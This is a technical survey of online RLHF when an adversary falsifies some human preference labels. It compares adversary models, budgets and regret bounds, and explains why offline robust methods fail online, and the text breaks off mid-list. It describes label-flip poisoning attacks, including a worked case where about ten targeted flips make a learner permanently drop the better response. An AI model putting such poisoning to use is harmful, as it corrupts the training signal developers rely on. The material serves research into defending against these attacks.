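# Online RLHF under adversarial corruption: why it is harder than offline robust learning, and what is guaranteed

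## Learning from a stream of human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, usually a language model, on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. In online RLHF, those judgements arrive while the model is still learning, and the outputs people compare next depend on what it has learned so far. Researchers who work on adversarial corruption study how much damage someone can do by falsifying a limited number of judgements, and which learning methods keep that damage small.

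Developers ask for comparisons because annotators find it easier to compare two answers than to give either one an absolute score (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*). Developers usually first fit a reward model, a function that scores every output, so that the outputs people chose score higher. They then adjust the language model towards outputs with high reward, and add a penalty for drifting far from the model they started with, the reference policy. (A policy is a rule for producing outputs; here it is the language model itself.) The penalty is needed because a reward model is only reliable on outputs like those that people compared. According to *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), training against such a model at first improves outputs by human standards but eventually leads to over-optimisation,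 where the reward score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving.

### The online loop

In each round of online RLHF, the learner, meaning the whole training system, receives a prompt and produces two responses, and a person picks the better one. The learner records the choice as a label, 1 if the first response won and 0 if the second did, and updates its estimate of what people like. It then uses the updated estimate to choose the pair of responses for the next prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* that ChatGPT sometimes asks its users to choose between two responses.

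Offline RLHF has no such loop. The initial model generates all the pairs, people label them, and training uses only that dataset. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of the loop on a language model with nine billion parameters. The online system updated itself after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, it drew sixteen candidate responses and requested a label for the pair on which the predictions of its hundred reward estimates varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline training on 200,000. A larger reward model, trained on real human choices, supplied the labels in place of people, so the result is good evidence about learning speed and weaker evidence about human annotators.

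Theorists call the loop a contextual dueling bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an action and observes only that action's outcome. Here the prompt is the context x, the responses are the actions a and b, and the outcome is which response wins the duel.

### From rewards to preferences

To prove anything about the loop one needs a rule that connects what people like with the labels they give. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model. Every response a to a prompt x has a reward r(x,a) that nobody observes, and a person prefers a to b with probability

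P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Only the difference between the rewards counts, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing.

The function σ is called the link function. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024), whose setup much of the later theory shares, allows any increasing, differentiable σ with σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, which makes the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to one. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) gives a natural interpretation of link functions, in which a person perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever looks higher. Gumbel-distributed errors give the Bradley-Terry model, and normally distributed errors give the older Thurstone-Mosteller model.

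Di and colleagues also assume that the reward is linear:

r(x,a) = θ·φ(x,a).

Here φ(x,a) is a known vector of d features describing the response, and θ is an unknown vector of d weights. Learning what people like means estimating θ. The feature vector has length at most 1 and θ has length at most B, so rewards lie between −B and B, and two rewards differ by at most 2B.

Take a toy case with two features, accuracy and brevity, and let θ = (1.6, 1.2), which has length 2. Response a has features (0.9, 0.2) and response b has (0.3, 0.5). Their rewards are 1.44 + 0.24 = 1.68 and 0.48 + 0.60 = 1.08. The difference is 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65. So an honest person prefers a about 65 times in 100, and the other 35 times picks the worse response. (With Thurstone-Mosteller and standard normal errors the figure would be 66.)

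How much a learner can infer from a label depends on the slope of σ. When two responses have similar rewards, the slope is steep. If the reward gap grows from 0 to 1, the better response's probability of being preferred rises from 50% to 73%. When one response is far better, the curve is nearly flat, and increasing the gap from 3 to 4 raises that probability only from 95% to 98%. A learner would need many labels to distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 4. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*.

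The constant κ is a lower bound on the slope of σ over the allowed range of reward differences. For Bradley-Terry, its largest valid value is 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)), which is 0.105 for B = 1, 0.018 for B = 2 and 0.000045 for B = 5. Many guarantees contain a factor 1/κ, so a bound that seems reasonable at B = 1 can be useless at B = 5. Zhang and colleagues write κ for the reciprocal, so in their notation a large κ is the bad case.

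### Counting the loss

Di and colleagues judge a learner by its cumulative regret over T rounds,

Regret(T) = Σ [2r(x_t, a*_t) − r(x_t, a_t) − r(x_t, b_t)], summed over t = 1, …, T,

where a*_t is the best available response to the prompt of round t. Both chosen responses count. If the best response in the toy case has reward 1.9, the round costs 3.8 − 1.68 − 1.08 = 1.04. Saha, in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, averages the two losses instead of adding them, and so does the recent *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026). The same behaviour then has half the regret, which is worth checking before comparing constants.

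Regret counts both responses, even though a user needs only one good answer. Saha counts the second because an ordinary bandit method looks for the choice with the highest payoff, and if the payoff is "the first response wins", that choice is to pit the best response against the worst one forever. Zhang and colleagues add a statistical reason. The reward gap between the two responses is never larger than the round's regret, so a learner with low regret on both is comparing responses of similar quality, where σ is steep and labels are informative. Comparing the best response with itself incurs no regret, but the label is then a coin flip whatever θ is, so the learner must accept some regret to gain information.

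Bengs and colleagues also study weak regret, a more lenient measure that counts only the shortfall of the better of the two responses. This leniency does not help much in the worst case. They prove that for any learner, there is a problem on which even weak regret grows at least in proportion to √(dT).

Another measure is the suboptimality of the final policy, which is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the policy the learner ends with. Liu and colleagues match regret to a company that learns from its live users, because every response reaches someone. They match suboptimality to a company that pays annotators, since it doesn't matter if annotators read bad answers during training, as long as the final policy is good and the labelling cost is low.

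A regret bound of order √T limits the loss during learning and also implies that a good final policy is available. Suppose a learner's regret is at most 20√T. After 10,000 rounds the total loss is at most 2,000, or 0.2 per round. After a million rounds it is at most 20,000, or 0.02 per round. The bound on the average loss falls as 1/√T, so a hundred times as many labels reduces it tenfold. If the regret bound is proportional to T instead, the average loss may never shrink. When the prompts come from a fixed distribution, a policy picked at random from the run has, in expectation, at most this average loss. A good final policy doesn't require low regret, though, because a learner could spend every round on informative but terrible pairs and still deliver an excellent policy at the end. Some papers therefore bound the final policy's loss directly. With uncorrupted labels, the online bounds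 in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) also shrink as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

### What the model keeps and what it drops

Zhang and colleagues describe dueling bandits as the framework underlying the theory of RLHF, and the fit is close. Liu and colleagues treat prompts as contexts, responses as actions and annotators as the environment. They find that almost all existing alignment methods fit this scheme, with offline training as the case where the loop runs only once. Dueling bandits keep the distinctive features of online RLHF, in which the learner observes only comparisons and chooses them itself. They are also simple enough for proofs, because the only unknown is a list of d numbers and the consequences of a choice end with the round.

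That last simplification treats a whole response as a single action, so the model cannot represent a conversation or a software agent in which an early step determines what is possible later. Asghari and colleagues leave multi-turn dialogue and agents to future work.

The linear reward is another idealisation. The simplest reward models in the experiment by Asghari and colleagues apply one linear layer to the language model's internal representation of the response, but training changes that representation too, whereas the theory assumes φ is known and fixed. Di and colleagues name this as a limitation of their work. Zhang and colleagues cover general reward functions, but their method requires solving an optimisation problem in every round, which they can only do approximately in practice.

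People also disagree with each other, and their combined preferences can form a cycle. Imagine three equally large groups of annotators who rank three responses as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce this, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Wu and colleagues instead use a general preference model without rewards and look for a policy that no rival beats on average, with the usual penalty for drift included. Most of the theory on corrupted labels assumes a single reward function, so "the true label" means a label from one idealised person with consistent tastes and some random error.

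### Acting on the most favourable plausible reward

The learner has to choose both good pairs and informative pairs, and these are often different. The classical solution is optimism, in which the learner maintains a confidence set of all reward functions that are plausible given the labels so far, and chooses pairs as if the most favourable of these functions were true.

Suppose response A is the current favourite. The learner's best estimate is that B is worse than A by 0.2, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.7 worse to 0.3 better. C is between 0.5 and 1.1 worse than A. A greedy learner, which trusts its best estimates, stays with A and may never find out whether B is better. An optimistic learner treats B as 0.3 better and compares it with A. It loses little if B really is that good; otherwise, the labels narrow the range until its upper end falls below zero, and the learner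 drops B. It never tries C, which cannot beat A under any plausible reward. The regret analysis uses the same reasoning: as long as the true reward stays in the plausible set, the loss in a round is at most proportional to the remaining uncertainty about the chosen pair, and each comparison reduces that uncertainty.

Di and colleagues implement this by scoring each pair of responses as the sum of their two estimated rewards and a bonus, which is larger when past comparisons provide less information about the difference between the responses. Nobody can list all plausible rewards for a neural network, so language-model methods build the optimism into training. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a family of these methods, which all add an exploration bonus to the training objective but differ in their details.

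A greedy learner can do well without optimism if the objective includes the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Wu and colleagues proved that its regret then grows only like log T, far slower than √T. The penalty makes the optimal policy give every response a probability within a fixed factor of the reference policy's, so the learner keeps trying different responses. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) sharpened the bound by removing a term for the complexity of the reward class. Both bounds grow exponentially as the penalty weakens, and both were proved for labels that follow the preference model.

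### When some of the labels are false

Di and colleagues add an adversary to the loop. After the person produces a true label, the adversary may flip it, and the learner receives only the result. The adversary can flip at most C labels over the whole run, and C is called the corruption budget. In practice, corruption can also happen without malice. Besides data poisoning, Weng and colleagues mention recording errors and privacy schemes that deliberately flip labels at random.

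The learner is not told which labels were flipped and cannot recognise an individual one. In the toy case, 35% of honest labels favour the worse response, so a vote for b is not evidence of tampering. The learner also cannot reliably check labels against its own estimate, because that estimate is based on the same labels. Flipped labels also affect which comparisons the learner requests later. If B is the better response, enough early flips against it can push its whole plausible range below zero. The optimistic learner then stops asking about B, so it does not get the honest labels that would have corrected the mistake.

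The learner must choose pairs and update its estimates so that regret still grows slowly with T when up to C of the T labels are false. It does not know which labels are false, and the adversary may have seen each pair before deciding whether to falsify its label.

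## Specifying what the adversary can do

A robustness guarantee limits regret against any adversary that follows certain rules. Guarantees that assume different rules can't be compared by their formulas alone. Two papers can both bound regret by a multiple of C, even though the same attack counts as 1 unit of C under one paper's rules and 45 under the other's. Anyone who designs a learner or judges a bound therefore has to specify first what the adversary can change, how its changes are added up, what it sees before it acts, and whether the learner knows the limit on their total.

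### What the adversary changes

Di and colleagues let the adversary flip labels after they are generated, which gives it complete control of any round it attacks. In the toy example, an adversary that wants to promote response b reverses every vote for a in the rounds it attacks, so the learner sees b win all of those rounds instead of 35 in 100. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) uses the same attack when labels also arrive late. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) applies it to comparisons of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.

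Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, place the corruption earlier, in the reward that the person perceives. The person then prefers a to b with probability

σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b) + c),

where c is the corruption. In the toy example the true reward gap is 0.6, and c = −0.2 lowers a's chance of winning only from 65% to 60%. To make b win 95 times in 100, c would have to be about −3.5. Cheng and colleagues have in mind people who are still finding out what they like, so they let the corruption fade: in round t it is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), for some ρ between 0 and 1. With ρ = 1/2 and a constant of 1, the shift can reach 1 in the first round, 0.1 in the hundredth and 0.01 in the ten-thousandth. This adversary looks much weaker than one that flips labels. Even so, Cheng and colleagues proved a lower bound on regret of the same order as the known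 ones for arbitrary flips, though for strongly concave reward functions instead of linear ones.

Weng and colleagues use Huber corruption, a classic model from robust statistics. Each label comes from the mixture

(1 − η)G + ηB,

where G is the honest distribution of the label, B is an arbitrary and unknown bad distribution, and η is below 1/2. With probability η, in other words, the learner receives a draw from B in place of an honest label. If B always favours response b and η is 10%, a's observed win rate falls from 65% to 58.5%. Not every draw from B is a false label, because 35% of honest labels would have favoured b anyway. Huber corruption can never move a preference probability by more than η, whereas an adversary who flips labels can move it all the way to 0 or 1 in the rounds it selects.

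In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025), the adversary can alter the recorded features of the trajectories as well as the labels. A guarantee against flipped labels does not cover this, because it assumes that the learner knows the true features.

### How the changes add up

Like Di and colleagues, Ni and Lai set a budget of C flips. Ni and Lai require the budget to hold on every run, not just on average. When learners observe numerical rewards, researchers usually measure corruption by adding up the sizes of the changes, as He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) do in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. For labels of 0 or 1, this sum equals the number of flips because each flip changes a label by 1.

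They no longer agree when the adversary shifts probabilities or perceived rewards. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies several sources of labels at once, such as annotators and automated judges. For each source, it adds up the distance between the source's preference probability and the ideal one, and limits the total to ω. A source that is off by 0.01 in each of 10,000 comparisons reaches a total of 100. An adversary could cause the same shift by flipping one label in a hundred on average, so ω and C are on roughly the same scale. A budget for perceived rewards is on a different scale because the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is never more than 1/4. Reward shifts that add up to 100 therefore change the preference probabilities by at most 25 in total.

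The size of C also depends on which comparisons it counts. *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) studies a fixed set of options without prompts. In its model, every pair of options has an outcome in every round, and C includes reversals of outcomes the learner doesn't see. Ten options form 45 pairs, so reversing every outcome in one round adds 45 to C. Under the rules of Di and colleagues, the same round adds 1, because the learner receives only one false label. The paper's regret bound depends only on reversals that involve the best option, of which there are at most nine per round in this example. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) counts only those reversals in its definition of C.

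*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate budget for each trajectory. The learner asks people m times to compare a trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory, and the adversary may change at most C of the m answers. With m = 1,000, C = 50 and 200 trajectories, the adversary may falsify 10,000 of the 200,000 labels. But it cannot concentrate them on a few trajectories, so no trajectory's average result moves by more than C/m, here five percentage points. The learner can reduce that limit by increasing m. This defence is unavailable in Ni and Lai's setting, where the learner gets one label per trajectory and C covers the whole run.

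### Converting a fraction into a budget

To compare a corruption fraction with a total budget, multiply it by the number of rounds:

C ≈ ηT.

With T = 10,000 and η = 1%, C is about 100, which equals √T. With T = 1,000,000 and the same η, C is about 10,000, which is ten times √T. When η is fixed, C grows in proportion to T, so any bound that is linear in C is also linear in T.

Suppose that a regret bound is √T + C, ignoring constants, and that the adversary corrupts a fixed fraction η of the labels, so C = ηT. With η = 1%, the bound is 200 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.02 per round. After a million rounds it is 11,000, or 0.011 per round, and the per-round bound stays above 0.01 however long the run. The two terms are equal when T = 1/η², which is 400 rounds for η = 5%, 10,000 for 1% and a million for 0.1%, and in longer runs the corruption term is larger. A learner that tolerates √T false labels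 without a worse rate therefore tolerates a smaller fraction as T grows, falling from 1% of 10,000 labels to 0.1% of a million.

The conversion is approximate because the number of bad draws under Huber corruption is random. In the example with 10,000 rounds, that number has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 10. A learner prepared for C = 100 would face more than 100 bad draws in nearly half of all runs, while C = 130 would almost always be enough.

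An adversary with a budget of 100 can use it all in the first 100 rounds, when the learner has the least data, whereas Huber corruption at 1% affects about one of those rounds. A guarantee against every adversary with a slightly larger budget therefore also covers Huber corruption with high probability, but a guarantee against Huber corruption does not cover every such adversary.

### What the adversary sees

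*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives the standard distinction between strong and weak adversaries. A strong adversary chooses its change after seeing the learner's action and the true outcome. A weak adversary must fix a change for every possible action before seeing either. According to *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026), a weak adversary may still know the learner's policy and the whole history, and the largest change it prepares each round counts against its budget, whichever action the learner takes.

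If the learner is deterministic, an adversary who knows its method and history can work out the next pair, so hiding the choice achieves little. Randomising the choice protects the learner against a weak adversary. If the learner picks one of 45 pairs at random and the adversary reverses one pair per round, only one reversal in 45 reaches the learner on average. Agarwal and colleagues randomise one of the two options for this reason. Randomising does not give this protection against a strong adversary, because every flip falls on a label the learner receives.

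The adversary of Agarwal and colleagues is unusual, because it sees a great deal and still has to act before the choice. Each round has three steps:

1. Nature draws an outcome for every pair of options.
2. The adversary sees all these outcomes and the learner's past choices, and reverses as many outcomes as it likes.
3. The learner chooses a pair and sees its outcome, which may be false.

The model adapts *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), where the adversary alters the rewards for every option before the learner picks one. Di and colleagues object that real adversaries usually know which pair the learner selected. *Attack and Defense on Dueling Bandits* (2025) adds that an adversary often cannot see all outcomes in advance, and that corrupting pairs the learner does not select wastes effort. These objections seem right for RLHF, because nobody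 labels the pairs that the learner does not ask about, so the requested label is the only one an adversary could see or falsify.

Other adversaries know less than a strong one. The adversaries in Cheng and colleagues and in Shi and colleagues can react to the pair, but they shift the person's preference probability before the person answers, so they cannot save their budget for answers they dislike. The adversary in Weng and colleagues is oblivious, meaning that in the online setting its bad distribution in a given round does not depend on the other samples. This reasonably describes a recording error, but not an attacker who watches the learner's requests and attacks when a good response is about to be ruled out.

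*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) first proved that, for linear bandits with numerical rewards, the achievable regret differs between weak and strong adversaries. A bound proved against a weak adversary therefore may not hold against a strong one.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* explains that under strong corruption, the false feedback depends on the action the learner took, so no linear reward fixed before the round could have produced it. Regret is also still measured in the true rewards, not the falsified ones. A theorist therefore can't treat strong corruption as a change in people's tastes and reuse a method for changing rewards.

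### Whether the learner knows the limit

Many methods take C as an input. Oh uses it to set how strongly the learner discounts uncertain comparisons, and Ni and Lai give their learner an upper bound on the number of flips. The guarantee then depends on the number supplied. If the operator enters 500, the bound is the one for 500 even if the adversary flips only 100 labels, and it no longer applies if the adversary flips 600. An operator can sometimes derive a limit from the way it collects labels. If an attacker controls at most two annotator accounts and each can submit 200 labels, C is at most 400.

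The methods of Agarwal and colleagues and of Saha and Gaillard do not require the learner to know C. In the setting of Agarwal and colleagues, C is random because the adversary reacts to random outcomes and to the learner's random choices. Di and colleagues consider both known and unknown C, as do He and colleagues. When C is unknown, the learner of Di and colleagues uses a guess. Cheng and colleagues assume that the learner knows the decay rate ρ.

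### Random errors and privacy noise

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model with no adversary, and 33.6% of them differed from the labels a noiseless judge would give. C is still zero in this experiment because all the labels follow the preference model.

People also make mistakes that the model does not include. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) separates random noise, caused by annotation errors or a lack of expertise, from attacks that select particular labels to steer training towards a target policy. The two need different treatment, as the toy example shows. If 20% of labels flip at random, a's win rate falls from 65% to 59%, and a still looks better. If an adversary flips the same number of labels but only ever against a, the win rate falls to 45%, and b looks better.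 Random flips at any rate below 50% shrink the gap without reversing it, but only if errors are equally likely in both directions. If annotators consistently favour long answers, for example, their errors do not average out, and a corruption model describes them better.

Saha and Gaillard prove their result for an adversary, but in their experiments each label flips at random with a probability of 20% or 40%. Those experiments provide evidence about random noise but little about targeted attacks.

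Privacy noise is easier still to handle, because the learner knows its rate. In randomised response, a device keeps each label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1 it flips 26.9% of labels. Over 10,000 rounds that is about 2,690 flips, 27 times √T, which would be a very heavy attack if an adversary chose them. But the learner can undo the effect on average. If f is the flip rate and q is the observed win rate, the true win rate is

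p = (q − f)/(1 − 2f).

In the toy example a's observed win rate is about 56.9%, and the formula returns 65%.

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) builds the known flip rate into the likelihood that the learner maximises in the offline setting. The flips still multiply the effective sample size by ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))². For ε = 1 this factor is 0.21, so 10,000 private labels are about as informative as 2,100 ordinary ones. Collecting more labels makes up for that loss, but it does not remove the bias from a fixed fraction of adversarial labels.

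When labels are both randomised for privacy and corrupted, the order matters. If a malicious annotator submits false labels before randomisation, the random flips dilute them, the learner's correction restores them to their original strength, and the bias remains of order η. If someone tampers with the labels after randomisation, the correction magnifies the tampering by (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). This factor is 2.2 for ε = 1, so corruption of 1% does as much harm as 2.2% would without privacy. Weng and colleagues find the same factor in their bounds.

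### The main models compared

| Paper | What the adversary changes | Limit | What it sees before acting | Does the learner know the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di and colleagues | The label, by a flip | C flips in total | The chosen pair and the true label | Both cases covered |
| Oh | The label, by a flip | C flips in total | The chosen pair and the true label | Yes |
| Ni and Lai | The label of a trajectory, by a flip | C flips in total | The trajectory and the true label | Yes, as an upper bound |
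| Yang and colleagues | The labels of a trajectory, by flips | C flips per trajectory | The trajectory and the true labels | Yes |
| Agarwal and colleagues | The outcome of any pair | C reversals over all pairs and rounds | All outcomes and past choices, but not the current choice | No |
| Saha and Gaillard | The outcome of any pair | C reversals involving the best option | As in Agarwal and colleagues | No |
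| Cheng and colleagues | The perceived reward | A fading shift, with a total of order T^ρ | The chosen pair and past choices, but not the person's answer | Yes, the rate ρ |
| Weng and colleagues | The distribution of the label | Probability η for each label | Nothing about other rounds | The loss function does not use η |

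## Why offline robust methods do not carry over

Several methods can learn a good policy from a fixed dataset in which an adversary has falsified some of the comparisons. Their guarantees no longer hold if an online learner reruns one of these methods after every round on all the labels received so far. The offline proofs assume the dataset is given, but an online learner's choices determine what data it collects.

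### What offline methods achieve

Mandal and colleagues start from N recorded comparisons of trajectories. Their attacker reads the whole dataset and then rewrites up to ηN of the comparisons. They call this Huber contamination, but this attacker is far more capable than the Huber corruption of Weng and colleagues, which strikes labels at random. Their general recipe has three steps:

1. Estimate the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood. The learner fits θ, sets aside the share η of comparisons whose labels are least probable under the fit, refits on the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving.
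2. Build a confidence set of rewards around the estimate.
3. Find the policy whose worst-case value over that set is highest, with an existing robust method for numerical rewards as a subroutine.

Trimming also discards some honest votes that look unlikely. An honest vote favours the worse response 35% of the time when the reward gap is 0.6, but only 5% of the time when the gap is 3, so the learner first discards votes against clearly better responses. Because the attacker can also alter features, the learner filters out comparisons with outlying features before any fitting.

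The remaining damage depends on coverage, and Mandal and colleagues prove a different rate for each of three coverage assumptions. The table omits the other factors in the bounds, which grow with the number of steps, the number of features and how poor the coverage is. The rates in the table apply when the dataset is large enough that corruption is the main source of error.

| Coverage assumption | What the data must contain | Order of the loss | At η = 1% | At η = 0.01% |
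|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | Informative comparisons in every feature direction | η · exp(√ln(1/η)) | 0.086 | 0.0021 |
| Low relative condition number | Enough comparisons in every direction that matters to the target policy | η^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| The same, plus a bounded generalised coverage ratio | In addition, good coverage of the target policy's average features | √η | 0.10 | 0.01 |

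The near-linear rate in the first row is hardly better than √η at 1% corruption, and is much better only when corruption is very rare. The fourth root arises because the subroutine returns only an approximate value for each candidate reward, so the learner has to estimate slopes from those values. This turns an error of order √η into one of order η^(1/4). A new subroutine that also returns slopes avoids this larger error.

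Uniform coverage is a demanding condition. It requires the average squared feature difference between the compared trajectories to be at least ξ in every direction, up to scaling, and the theorem needs ξ ≥ 5η. In a one-step problem with 100 features and feature vectors of length at most 1, the squared difference between two vectors is at most 4. This total is spread over 100 directions, so the average squared difference is at most 0.04 in at least one of them. The theorem therefore covers corruption only up to η = 0.04/5, or 0.8%.

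Weng and colleagues obtain a linear rate for their weaker adversary. They study SquareχPO, a method that trains a language model directly on labels, without a separate reward model. It fits predicted preferences to the labels by least squares and penalises policies that move far from the reference policy, which generated the data. With n comparisons, its loss relative to a target policy π* is at most of order

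K(π*) · (√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + η),

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and K(π*) is a coverage factor. The method itself is older, and its previous bound had √η in place of η. The improvement comes from a tighter account of the squared error. Huber corruption moves the average of a label coded as ±1 by at most 2η, so it adds a squared error of order η², and the square root of that is of order η. The previous analysis allowed a squared error of order η. At 1% corruption, the term falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

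The coverage factor K(π*) can undo this gain. It equals e^(2R)(V/R)√A, where R is the largest reward, V ≥ R limits how strongly the candidate policies can favour one response over another, and A is the average, over π*'s responses, of π*'s probability divided by the reference policy's. Suppose R = V = 1 and π* produces its typical responses 100 times as often as the reference policy does. Then K(π*) is about 74, and 1% corruption contributes 0.74, ignoring constant factors, on a reward range of 1. If the reference policy already matches π*, the same corruption contributes 0.074.

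*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier method, R3M, which treats false labels as sparse outliers. R3M adds a separate correction term to the reward difference in each comparison and penalizes the size of the corrections, which keeps most of them at zero. With s outliers among n labels and m unknown rewards, the squared error is of order (s + m)/n. Up to about m outliers therefore leave the rate unchanged, but the error vanishes for large n only if s grows more slowly than n, which is not the case when a fixed fraction of labels is false. The error also measures only reward differences between responses that are compared in the dataset.

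*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the offline theory to several agents with separate preferences. Its bound on the distance from an equilibrium is again nearly linear in η under uniform coverage, and of order √η when the data cover only an equilibrium and deviations from it by a single agent.

### A hundred harmless flips and ten fatal ones

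In the toy pair, honest people prefer a to b 65 times in 100, so an offline dataset with 1,000 comparisons of the pair contains about 650 votes for a. An adversary who flips 100 of those votes lowers a's win rate to about 0.55, and a still looks better. Each flip moves the win rate by 1/1,000, so 100 flips cannot move it by more than 0.1, whichever labels the adversary selects.

Suppose an online learner compares a with b and permanently drops whichever response is first to lose ten times. A strong adversary flips every vote for a, so the learner drops a after ten rounds. This takes at most ten flips, and only 6.5 on average, because some honest votes already favor b. The learner then shows b twice in every round, with a regret of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 each time. Over 10,000 rounds, its total regret is about 12,000, although at most 0.1% of the labels are false. The honest labels that follow can't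 correct the mistake, because they all compare b with itself and contain no information about a.

Even with no adversary, the ten-loss rule would drop a about 9% of the time. A more careful learner could keep a until its win rate over n comparisons falls below one half by more than √(ln T/n), which makes an accidental drop very unlikely. If the adversary flips every vote for a, this learner drops a after 37 comparisons when T = 10,000, and after 56 when T = 1,000,000. The attack takes about 24 flips in the shorter run and 36 in the longer one, so a run a hundred times longer needs only about 50% more flips.

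*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes this weakness in standard methods for bandits with numerical rewards. These methods base most of their decisions on a short initial phase, so an adversary can permanently eliminate the best option by corrupting on the order of log T rewards.

A learner can avoid the permanent loss. The method in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* works in phases of increasing length and tries every option at least a few times in each. It judges the options only by the previous phase, so the effect of an early attack fades. Corruption then adds an amount proportional to the number of options times C to the regret, whereas in the method of Lykouris and colleagues it multiplies the regret. But the guarantee assumes that the adversary acts before the learner makes its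 random choice, and a learner cannot keep retrying every possible response of a language model.

### The other obstacles

A label has more influence when the learner has few others like it. Suppose that two responses differ by one unit in a single feature, that σ has its steepest slope of 1/4, and that the learner fits θ with a standard penalty that pulls it towards zero. With a penalty weight of 1, one flip among n comparisons changes the estimated reward gap by about

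1/(1 + n/4).

This is 0.8 when n = 1 and 0.004 when n = 1,000. The true gap in the toy example is 0.6, so one early flip can outweigh it. With many features, the problem returns whenever the learner tries a new direction, even late in the run. Ni and Lai therefore give less weight to comparisons in poorly estimated directions.

In the offline setting, assuming uniform coverage rules out this problem. To satisfy the same assumption, an online learner would have to devote a fixed share of its comparisons to every direction, including those where one of the responses is bad. If 5% of rounds each add 1 to regret, regret grows as 0.05T. To keep regret low, the learner must concentrate on good responses, which makes its data uneven.

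The timing of the attack also matters. If the adversary uses its budget of 100 flips in the first 100 rounds, false labels make up all of the data at that point, 10% after 1,000 rounds, and 1% after the final 10,000. At round 100, a trimming method set to η = 1% would discard only one label, and a method set to discard 100 labels would have none left. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* describes earlier work that avoids this problem by assuming that the adversary corrupts at most a share η of the labels up to any round. With η = 1%, the first flip could then come no earlier than round 100, but an attacker who wants to mislead the learner has no reason to wait that long.

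The learner also cannot filter the complete dataset before it acts. Trimming detects false labels because they are inconsistent with a larger number of honest ones, which have not yet been collected in the early rounds. The learner can filter again later and correct its estimate, but it cannot take back the responses it has already shown, and it has no labels for the comparisons it did not request.

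Discounting suspicious data can still work when the data arrive as a stream. In *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020) studied regression and contextual bandits with numerical outcomes under Huber corruption, where the sequence of tasks can be adversarial. They proved that standard robust estimators that minimise a convex penalty on the errors fail in this setting, but a method that alternates between least squares and reweighting the data achieves an essentially optimal dependence on η.

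An offline error bound covers one estimate from one dataset. Online, a bad estimate in any round can misdirect the next comparison, so the bound has to hold in all T rounds at once. Covering every round loosens the bound only modestly. For example, if the permitted failure probability is 5% and T = 10,000, dividing it among the rounds raises a logarithm in the bound from ln 20 = 3.0 to ln 200,000 = 12.2, which roughly doubles the bound's statistical part. Dependence between rounds is a more serious problem, because each online pair depends on earlier labels, including the false ones. Mandal and colleagues instead assume that fixed policies generate the trajectories. Di and colleagues needed a proof that allows for dependence between rounds and covers every round.

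The theorem for uniform coverage also requires a dataset of order (d + log(1/δ))/η², even in a one-step problem. With d = 10, η = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 130,000 comparisons before constants, and the theorem gives no guarantee for rounds before that many have been collected. Mandal and colleagues impose this size requirement to keep their formulas simple. A version for smaller datasets would apply sooner, but with a larger error.

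Even if the offline guarantee held in every round, the losses would add up. Suppose the adversary uses 100 flips in the first 100 rounds, the loss per round is at most 1, and η in each round is the share of false labels so far. Ignoring constants, the loss from corruption over 10,000 rounds is then about:

- 560 if the offline rate is η;
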